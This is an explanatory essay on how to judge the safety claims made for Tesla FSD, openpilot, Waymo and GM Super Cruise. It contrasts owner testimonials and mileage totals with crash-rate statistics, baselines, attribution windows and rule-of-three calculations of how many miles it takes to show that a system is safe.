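# Driving-automation safety claims based on user experience instead of audited data

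## What would count as evidence that a driving system is safe?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of a driver's work, including steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Arguments about its safety mostly concern three products. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as a feature of its own cars. Comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source software that steers and brakes many ordinary cars once the owner fits a small device. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat.

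Supporters call all three safe and cite very different kinds of evidence, including an owner's account of a perfect commute, a video of a difficult left turn, a fleet's total mileage, and a comparison of crash rates. Judging this evidence requires a few terms, mostly from road-safety research.

### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation, from 0 to 5, that companies and regulators cite. A Level 2 (driver assistance) system, like FSD or openpilot, steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout and remains responsible. In a chart for general readers, SAE (2022) tells Level 2 users that "you are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with their feet off the pedals. A Level 4 (driverless) system, like the one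 in Waymo's taxis, does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and needs no human ready to take over.

A driving system's automation level indicates who is responsible, but it reveals very little about how well the system drives. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval of FSD. A car can cross a city without its owner touching the controls and still be Level 2, because the design relies on the owner to catch its mistakes.

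A Level 2 system's safety record measures the combined performance of the driver and the software. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this. In every automated trial, the researchers programmed a simulated car to head, without warning, towards a possible side collision with a motorcycle. The software made the same kind of error each time, and whether a crash followed depended on the driver. If an attentive driver prevented the crash, a crash log would not record the software's error.

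A low crash rate for a Level 2 system could come from good software or from good drivers covering for poor software, and the rate alone does not show which. Tesla itself attributes its collision figures to the system, the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive. The driver and the software can also perform badly together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible for 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of these an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash.

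A driverless system's safety record is easier to interpret than a supervised system's because no human supervisor was there to prevent or cause crashes. This applies only to miles driven without a safety driver, since Level 4 developers also test with one on board.

### Crashes and miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Suppose fleet A had 10 crashes in 20 million miles last year, and fleet B had 2 crashes in 1 million miles. B had fewer crashes, but its rate was 2 per million miles, four times A's rate of 0.5. Mileage alone doesn't show that a fleet is safe either, because A could have driven the same 20 million miles and crashed 1,000 times.

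Safety claims sometimes give the number of collisions without the miles driven, or the miles without the collisions. In a dossier for European regulators, Tesla says that owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD active. The dossier gives collision rates elsewhere, but the mileage alone does not show how risky the system is.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows why crash counts need to be paired with mileage. Its researchers counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police: 89 for Waymo, 50 for its then rival Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo had the most, but only Waymo published its mileage, so crash rates for the other two can't be calculated from public data. Waymo's cars had 64 of their 89 crashes in about 50 million driverless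 miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same places, which is based on the study's totals as given by Collision Repair Mag: 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles.

The fair comparison for a fleet is the national rate of crashed vehicles, not of crashes, because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's safety data page gives national totals for 2022 of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look nearly twice as dangerous if it were compared with the rate of crashes.

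Crash rates also depend on the kind of road. In North America in 2025, by Tesla's figures, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, against 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. If both groups crashed once per million miles on highways and three times per million elsewhere, pooling all roads would give FSD 1.74 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.08. FSD would appear 16% safer even though the two were equally safe on each kind of road. Tesla's dossier avoids this particular error by comparing within each class of road instead of relying on a single pooled number.

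### How bad a crash

Crashes range from a scrape to a death, and each step up the scale removes most of the events below it.

- **Any contact.** Until a 2025 amendment, the federal crash-reporting order made driverless operators report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. By Waymo's estimate, 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.
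- **Police-reported.** This is the usual measure for human drivers, and it depends on somebody making the report. IIHS says that around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported.
- **Tow-away.** A tow normally suggests serious damage. For robotaxis it may not. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle left on a tow truck and 159 in which the other party's did. Jang's explanation is that operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage.
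- **Airbag deployment.** NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve one.
- **Serious injury.** In police records this generally means an incapacitating injury, and published rates often add deaths to it.
- **Death.** *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles.

A crash rate is close to meaningless unless the company says how severe a crash must be to count. According to the human benchmarks on Waymo's page, human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 crashes with any injury per million miles, 1.61 with an airbag deployment and 0.21 with a serious injury or death. If a company announced 0.5 crashes per million miles, that would be less than one-seventh of the human rate for crashes with any injury, but more than twice the human rate for crashes with a serious injury or death.

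### Compared with whom

The baseline is the crash rate of the drivers and vehicles that the system is compared with. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated-vehicle safety, raised the difficulty of choosing one in Streetsblog USA (2022) when he asked, "which human driver are you talking about?" Location alone can determine the result. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 3 would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but a higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix.

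The vehicle matters too, since a new car with automatic braking crashes less than an old one without it. The driver's condition also matters, and an all-drivers baseline includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this baseline as a measure of the status quo, which seems reasonable when the question is whether a city's streets are becoming safer. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful friend would want a stricter baseline, which is hard to build because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

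### Who had control at the moment of impact

A disengagement occurs when either the driver or the system ends automated control during a drive. It is critical if the person recording it judges that it was necessary for safety. Many disengagements are trivial, such as when the driver wants a different lane or has arrived.

Disengagements complicate crash counts because the automation can disengage just before a collision. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes of supervised test vehicles in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 18% of them, or about 26, the automation had disengaged right before the crash, so a count limited to crashes with the system active at impact would exclude them. Crash reports also omit cases in which a safety driver took over in time to prevent a crash.

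A driving system may disengage just before a crash, so analysts count the crash against the system if it was active within a set period beforehand, called the attribution window. The Drive reported that NHTSA had found at least 16 crashes in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Without an attribution window, these would be counted as crashes under human driving.

The length of the window between disengagement and crash is a judgement call. The federal reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), uses 30 seconds. Tesla uses five for its own statistics, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation identified 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off the automated steering without meaning to. 43 of those crashes came less than five seconds later, which gives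 some idea of what a five-second window would catch. A long window can attribute to the system a mistake the driver made well after taking over. Either length is defensible, but rates that use different windows are not comparable.

### What an outsider can check

The most useful way to compare the kinds of evidence people offer for a driving system's safety is by how much of each an outsider can verify. They are listed below, roughly from least to most verifiable.

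A testimonial is a user's account of how well or safely a system drove. Readers can't check any of it, including whether the driver noticed the near misses. Forum consensus is many testimonials that agree. Readers can also see objections and the replies to them, but they still can't see the drives or know what people who never post would say.

A video shows what the car did on one road on one day, but viewers can't tell how many other drives the uploader left out. When the IIHS study appeared, Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, who wanted the technology judged on consistent data and not on "a single viral video". Adkins had alarming clips in mind, but the point applies equally to impressive ones.

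A crowdsourced log is a shared database in which owners enter their miles and disengagements. Anyone with the entries can recalculate the rate of disengagements per mile, but volunteers may not have entered their bad drives as faithfully as their good ones.

Company statistics can cover an entire fleet automatically, so they do not depend on volunteers. But outsiders usually see only totals and have to trust the company's definitions and count. Tesla discloses that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, but readers cannot correct for these factors without the underlying records.

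Mandatory crash reports go to a regulator that can punish companies for false or missing ones. Under the NHTSA order, the penalty can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The public can read individual crash records, though companies may ask to keep the narratives confidential. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not submit their mileage, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crashes per mile.

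Audited data are records whose definitions, completeness and calculations an independent party has checked, with access to the underlying data. Waymo's figures partly meet this standard. The company lists the federal report behind each crash it counts, so others can check the count. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives and decided for themselves which crashes to include. But they took the mileage from Waymo's own publications, and outsiders have checked it much less thoroughly than the crash counts.

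This ranking is based on how well readers can check each kind of evidence. A testimonial may well be true, but a reader has no way to tell whether it is.

### Why everyday impressions mislead

An event is safety-critical if it could injure or kill someone unless a person or system responds correctly. Failing to see a cyclist at dusk is safety-critical, unlike hesitating at a green light, which is only annoying. Safety-critical events are rare in ordinary driving, and *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) argued that this makes road testing alone an inefficient way to find them.

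At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year is in a police-reported crash about once in 25 years. At the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, the same person would have to drive for about 6,000 years before expecting a fatal crash. An owner's impressions therefore come almost entirely from events that have little to do with serious harm, such as smooth braking, confident merging and good lane choice. If a system crashed five times as often as the average driver, that owner would still average about five years between crashes, and most owners would have no crash in their first year.

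## How do developers and their supporters use user experience to claim safety?

In 2025 comma.ai advertised openpilot with mileage and customers' praise under a single heading, "Proven on the road". The company said that more than 10,000 users had driven over 100 million miles with its device running, and that openpilot had done 56% of that driving under their supervision. The praise came from social media posts written between 2021 and 2023. One customer reported driving from Prague to Belgrade and back without issues, and another found a 7,100-mile cross-country trip relaxing. Most of the posts were about comfort and value for money. Comma.ai did not give a crash count alongside the mileage.

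### Openpilot's test scores and safety design

Openpilot's supporters can also point to an independent result. *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), a report for the car industry by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, compared 18 systems. The Comma Two, the device that then ran openpilot, came first with 78 points, ahead of General Motors' (GM) hands-free highway system, Super Cruise, with 69 and Tesla's Autopilot with 57. The public ranking a month earlier had left out the Comma Two, and Gastelu (2020) reported Super Cruise as the clear winner. The Drive wrote that openpilot had seemingly embarrassed the rest of the industry.

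None of the 36 tests behind the score used crash data. Twenty covered steering and speed control, such as how often the car touched a lane line and how smoothly it braked. Seven covered controls and displays. The other nine dealt mainly with how well the system monitored the driver, what it did if the driver stopped responding, and whether it kept to suitable roads. Testers ran the tests on a track and on repeated laps of a 30-mile public route.

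Consumer Reports fitted the Comma Two to a 2020 Toyota Corolla, and Toyota's own system scored 40 on the same model. This is decent evidence that openpilot assisted drivers better than Toyota's system on these tests, and good driver monitoring could plausibly prevent crashes. But the tests didn't measure how often openpilot users crash. Consumer Reports also found the acceleration and braking harsh, and said that it did not endorse aftermarket modifications for all consumers.

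Comma.ai publishes a good deal about its engineering. Its *Safety* document sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. At the steering limit, openpilot needs 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. That is roughly the gap between a centred car and the lane line on an American highway, so even when the limit works, the driver may have less than a second to catch a bad steering error.

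The project's readme, *openpilot*, describes automated tests that run on every code change and a closet where ten devices continuously replay recorded routes. These tests can catch software that breaks its own limits, but they don't measure how often drivers react in time. Neither document gives a crash rate.

The readme also describes openpilot as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and not a product. Its licence terms require users to indemnify comma.ai by covering its losses and legal fees if their use of the software leads to a claim. Open-source licences routinely disclaim any warranty, but making users pay the developer's costs goes further and is hard to reconcile with "Proven on the road".

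Supporters make stronger claims than the company does. In *Totally Off Topic*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, one openpilot user cited the Consumer Reports ranking, argued that open code is safer because more people look at it, and repeatedly asked critics what specific harm they feared. The user also said there was "no chance" of the driver losing control. Another member replied that nobody who had debugged real production software could say that. The user conceded the point and made a weaker claim, that there was no reason to think openpilot was riskier than Tesla's or Ford's systems. Testing that claim would require crash rates for all three. Elsewhere in the thread, the user accused a critic of relying on "anecdote or conjecture", then linked to research on lane-departure warnings, a different feature.

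### Tesla's miles and its owners' stories

Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising. It reaches buyers through its website, YouTube, Instagram, sales events and chief executive Elon Musk's personal Twitter account, according to a court order quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Mileage totals suit this kind of promotion because they are short enough for a social media post. In August 2024, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised Tops 1.6 Billion Total Miles Driven* (2024) reported one such announcement by Tesla executive Omead Afshar. The total reached 10 billion miles in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the 'acid test' for Tesla's self-driving is sleeping through your commute*.

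Supporters also calculate their own safety figures. In October 2025, Krajekian publicised one such calculation, from a Facebook post, in *Tesla's FSD Might Be 200 Times Safer Than Human Drivers*. The post divided 5.3 billion FSD miles by 55 recorded traffic violations to get about 97 million miles per violation. It compared this with fewer than 500,000 miles per crash for American drivers and concluded that FSD was more than 200 times safer.

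The 55 violations appear to come from a new NHTSA investigation into particular kinds of error, such as running red lights, so they are far from a full count of crashes. The Next Web reports that Tesla's own safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD. At that rate, 5.3 billion miles would include about 1,000 major collisions. The post also puts the American average at 7.9 million miles per death, but the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles equals about 75 million miles per death.

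Krajekian adds owners' stories to the arithmetic. One owner believes that FSD saved him and his wife from hitting a moose in Alaska, and another reported crossing three states in heavy rain without intervening. Krajekian also mentions a Model Y that crossed several lanes and hit divider posts at 65 mph. He calls such incidents rare but gives no count of them or of the rescues.

Some enthusiasts use data as well as personal experience. In *Tesla Autopilot part 2*, Brandon (2021) asked whether Autopilot was safe and answered first from his own experience, then from data. He concluded only that Autopilot was safe when used responsibly and that its convenience features made little difference to road safety.

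Tesla's executives have cited how FSD feels as well as statistics, such as the claim that it is ten times safer than a human driver. According to Reuters, Musk told shareholders in November 2025, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," and added that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics first. Six months later the company had still not allowed it. Musk has also called falling asleep in the car and waking up at the destination the "acid test" of autonomy. This is a very weak test of safety, because a car that killed someone once every million miles would be about 75 times as deadly as the national average but would still pass the test on about 66,000 15-mile commutes for each death.

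Tesla cites crash rates when the anecdotes are unfavorable. Its *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* responded to a critical Washington Post article by calling the article's cases "anecdotes" and citing one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022, compared with one per 1.40 million without it. Regardless of how reliable those figures are, the objection to anecdotes is sound, and it applies equally to favorable anecdotes such as the moose story.

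### GM's crash-free miles

GM has gone further than comma.ai or Tesla by claiming a crash-free record. In February 2024 it announced that customers had driven more than 160 million miles "accident-free" with Super Cruise (GM, 2024). It also reported that over 80% of surveyed owners found driving more relaxing with the system. By October 2025 GM was claiming over 700 million hands-free miles with "zero reported crashes attributed to the system".

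The later wording is much more careful. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, 700 million miles would produce about 2,300. Crashes are less frequent on highways, where Super Cruise works, but even a tenth of the national rate would mean about 230, since other drivers would still hit some of the cars using it. It is therefore very unlikely that those cars had no crashes at all. The claim makes more sense as a statement that no crash was blamed on Super Cruise. The driver of a Level 2 system is responsible throughout, which makes it easy to blame a crash on the driver for not stepping in, and the announcement does not say who decided what caused each crash or by what rule.

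InsideEVs overlooked that distinction when it reported GM's figure as a "shockingly low accident rate". A count of crashes blamed on the system does not show how many accidents occurred. When the total reached a billion miles in April 2026, GM (2026) presented it as a sign of customers' "affinity and trust" and made no claim about crashes.

### The argument they share

Behind the testimonials, mileage totals and crash-free claims is roughly the same argument:

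1. Many people use the system, over many miles.
2. They report few serious problems.
3. If the system were seriously dangerous, their reports would show it.
4. Therefore the system is safe.

The logic is mostly fine. If serious danger would show up in users' reports and hasn't, the system is not seriously dangerous. The mileage matters because it is supposed to have given any danger time to appear. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that danger would show up in users' reports, and supporters seldom state that assumption, let alone defend it. The forum user who kept asking critics to name a specific harm assumed this too.

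A system could also fall short of "seriously dangerous" and still crash more often than the drivers it assists. For FSD, openpilot and Super Cruise, any safety the reports show reflects the software and its supervising driver together. Musk's remark about texting would use that joint record as a reason to supervise less, but less supervision would change the combination that produced the record.

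The next section covers how many miles it would take for serious danger to show up. The two after that cover whether users notice and report problems, and whether the videos they post are a fair sample of their driving.

### What users see that testers miss

The best case for relying on users is that they drive in more varied conditions than testers do. Consumer Reports had a track and a 30-mile loop, while GM's customers used Super Cruise on 28.7 million trips in a year, through weather and traffic that test planners would not think to arrange. GM describes this variety as a feedback loop that helps it improve the system. Some faults will probably appear only in customer use.

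Public complaints can also get faults fixed. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often launched projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Openpilot's developers invite anyone to inspect the code and file a report.

This is a good argument for collecting users' reports and acting on them, but a weaker one for treating a shortage of reports as proof of safety. One video can show that a watch can blind a camera, but not how often that happens or which other faults nobody has noticed yet.

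The same caution applies to critics. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who annotated driving footage to train the software, and seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They had seen failures that most owners never see, including near misses with pedestrians. But they saw only the clips Tesla assigned them, and Reuters did not view the footage. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures happened, but they don't establish how many miles of ordinary driving lay between failures.

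### How the law has treated such claims

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with the names companies give their systems and the abilities they claim for them, which are easier to judge than the systems' safety. On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver assistance. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also cites Tesla's statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to Electrek (2026), the judge who heard the case wrote that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

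The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

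In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked a California court to overturn the ruling. EVmagz reports that Tesla argued the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could drive unsupervised. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in China's Anhui province, and three people died. According to Xiaomi, driver assistance had been steering until seconds before the impact. In April, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do or advertise them falsely.

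Tesla's customers have had less success than California's regulator. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) covered claims of false advertising, fraud and negligence. An appeals court overturned the order on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues, but not as a class action. The reasoning could make it hard to bring a class action over claims that spread through posts and owners' videos, since different buyers will have seen different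 ones.

Perera (2025), in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, reported that the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors over the technology's capabilities and safety record, because they had not identified any false statement they could sue over.

Nobody in the federal government has publicly addressed Tesla's safety statistics themselves. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims for an investigation published in May 2026, the agency redirected the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, but this was not a formal referral for enforcement. The commission declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla at that point.

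## How many trouble-free miles does it take to show that a system is safe?

A mileage total supports a safety claim only if a dangerous system would probably have crashed within that distance. The rarer the type of crash, the more miles are needed, and a short calculation gives the number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system crashes r times per mile on average, and each mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the miles before it. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The expected number of crashes is rn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is:

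P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

For a clean record k is zero, and the formula shrinks to P(0) = e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

A clean record can rule out high crash rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero, because a system with a low enough rate would probably have a clean record too. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have left the record clean less than 5% of the time. At a rate of r crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

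Waymo passed one million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in January 2023, and its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reported no injuries. The rule of three puts the upper bound at three injury crashes per million miles. Nationally, about 0.93 vehicles per million miles are in an injury crash, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have had no injury crashes in its first million miles 39% of the time. Waymo called its results further evidence that the system reduces injuries and deaths. The lack of injuries was weak evidence for this claim, since it was also consistent with an injury rate three times the national one. The later IIHS study covered far more miles, enough to show a difference from human drivers.

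The 95% means that a system whose true rate is above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good run, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

Medical researchers also use the rule of three when no patient in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. The rule accounts for the number of patients but assumes that the investigators missed nothing.

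### Hundreds of millions of miles for deaths

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest US rate, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 294 million death-free miles. But death rates are usually higher in the second half of the year, so a full-year rate is a better basis for the calculation. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 272 million miles. The requirement also varies by state. Rhode Island's rate of 0.47 would require about 640 million miles, and New Mexico's rate of 1.59 about 190 million.

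In *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The test is also very hard to pass. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of having none. A system twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same bound rises to about 435 million miles.

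Most real fleets will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate. If a fleet has had x deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. Narrowing the interval to within 20% of x takes 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

Showing an improvement over humans takes a similar distance. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the system's true rate, the miles required are:

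n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and the 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers then takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the system about 99. Counts of that size can vary by ten or so in either direction by chance, so a smaller sample can't reliably separate them. Without the 80% requirement, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the study would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. With both requirements, showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

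Kalra and Paddock's RAND report estimated that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years and concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. Events have since proved Jones right, as FSD had passed 10 billion miles by May 2026. But the report was about proving safety before release, and its conclusion still holds there, because Tesla could reach 10 billion miles only with customers already driving the system on public roads.

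### What the engineers knew beforehand

The RAND calculation uses mileage as the only evidence. Zhao and colleagues instead asked how much confidence trouble-free miles should add to what the engineering already justified.

In their example, a company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and before road testing an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. To be cautious, the method assigns the other 10% to a death rate barely worse than that of human drivers, the least favourable assumption for the safety claim. The odds that the system is at least as safe as human drivers therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and 69 million such miles are enough. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

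So two assessors can both reason correctly from the same clean record and still disagree about whether it shows that the system is safe. Their conclusions depend largely on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might justify it, because engineers can verify such a system more thoroughly than machine-learning software. A supporter who cites only mileage gives outsiders no reason to start with that much confidence.

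### One driver's clean year

A single owner's experience is much weaker evidence. If a normal system has one major crash per million miles, it would average 0.01 major crashes over a 10,000-mile year, with a probability of e^(−0.01), or 99.0%, of having none. A system ten times as dangerous would average 0.1, with a probability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of having none.

The clean year therefore favours the safer system by a factor of 99.0/90.5, or about 1.09. Someone who thought the two equally likely at the start of the year should now give the safer one a probability of about 52%. At this rate, it would take 33 clean years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

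The owner would learn far more from a crash, since a major crash during the year is about 9 times as likely with the dangerous system as with the safer one. A collection of testimonials that leaves out crashes therefore omits the most informative cases.

Together, 1,000 such drivers would cover 10 million miles in a year. Over that distance, the normal system should have about 10 crashes and the dangerous one about 100. That difference is too large for chance to plausibly hide. The normal system would have more than 20 crashes only about once in 600 such years, and the dangerous one would almost never have fewer than 70.

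This part of the argument from mileage is sound, but only if somebody counts every crash. If nine in ten of the dangerous system's crashes go uncounted, the total is 10, the same as expected from a normal system. Adding drivers doesn't help, because with a million drivers the total would be 10,000, which is again the number expected from a normal system.

### Zero known crashes

A post on a Tesla owners' forum applied this kind of pooling to FSD Beta, the early version that Tesla released to selected owners. The writer assumed that 100,000 testers had each driven 1,000 miles, for a total of 100 million miles, with no crashes. The writer concluded that FSD Beta under human supervision was at least 500 times safer than the average human, and that anyone who disagreed was either ignorant of statistics or malicious.

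Some of the statistics are right. The writer understood that a count of zero gives a one-sided interval, which puts an upper limit on the risk but no lower limit, and conceded that the software had been changing during the count. 100 million miles with truly no crashes would also be overwhelming evidence, because the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles predicts about 330 over that distance.

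The multiple is too high even on the post's assumptions. A factor of 500 implies that humans crash once every 200,000 miles, or 500 times in 100 million miles, compared with one crash for FSD. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three FSD crashes, so the post should have claimed "at least 167 times safer". The post also argued that two miles per tester would have been enough to expect a crash if FSD were more dangerous than human driving. That is a total of 200,000 miles, and a driver with the post's human crash rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash.

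Those errors are minor compared with the fact that nobody had counted the crashes. Supporters commonly believed there had been zero, and in January 2022 the investor Ross Gerber tweeted that there had been "not one accident or injury" since the launch. Elon Musk replied, "Correct." Drivers had already filed reports that contradicted this, according to The Columbian's *Musk backed a boast of zero self-driving Tesla crashes*. One Model Y owner had complained to NHTSA that FSD Beta caused a crash, though Electrek noted that nobody had confirmed the claim.

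Even without those reports, the zero should have looked as suspicious as GM's crash-free record, since other drivers would have hit some of the cars. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo recorded 20 contacts, most of them minor, and in more than half a human driver hit a stationary Waymo. At that rate, even a flawless car would have been hit over 1,000 times in 100 million miles. The figure for Teslas would be lower, because Waymo drove in dense cities and recorded contacts that no owner would bother to report, but it would hardly be zero. It is more likely that the people counting never heard about most of the crashes.

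Tesla later published its own figure, which InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats* gives as one crash with an airbag deployment per 3.2 million miles on FSD Beta, compared with a US average of one per 600,000 miles. At Tesla's rate, 100 million miles would include about 31 such crashes. The ratio between the two figures is about 5, far below 500, even if the comparison is fair.

To its credit, the post specified "human-supervised", but it concluded that criticism of FSD's safety had no basis. The supervision is a reason to doubt that conclusion. If software makes an error that would cause a crash every 1,000 miles, and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, they crash once per million miles. If the drivers relax and catch only 990, they crash ten times as often with the same software.

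The early testers were probably more alert and careful than typical drivers. According to Electrek, Tesla said it was releasing the feature first to customers it considered "safer drivers". CleanTechnica's *Hey, NTSB, Where's The Evidence Tesla's FSD Beta Is Dangerous?* (2021) mentioned that Tesla removed inattentive drivers from the programme, then made an earlier version of the zero-crash argument. A group selected for careful driving should crash less than average with or without FSD.

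### What a software update does to the count

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant crash rate, but driving software changes often. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, split evenly among ten software versions, the pooled miles support an upper bound of one death per 100 million miles for the average of those versions. The newest version has driven only 30 million of those miles, which support an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the national rate.

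Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, since the update may leave most of the software unchanged. How much those miles count depends on how confident the assessor is that the update made nothing worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for the car in their earlier example, which had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million.

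That last figure is, oddly, higher than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version had met its design target, but has no such direct confidence in the new version, only an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one. A company could avoid the extra miles by producing the same engineering evidence for each new version, which seems reasonable to ask. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes the general point that uncertainty about a change often outweighs everything learned from the old system.

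A software update that improves a car's driving can make the car less safe, because a backup system designed around the old software's mistakes may miss new ones. In a Level 2 car the driver is the backup, and an update that removes frequent small errors may leave the driver less prepared for a rare large one.

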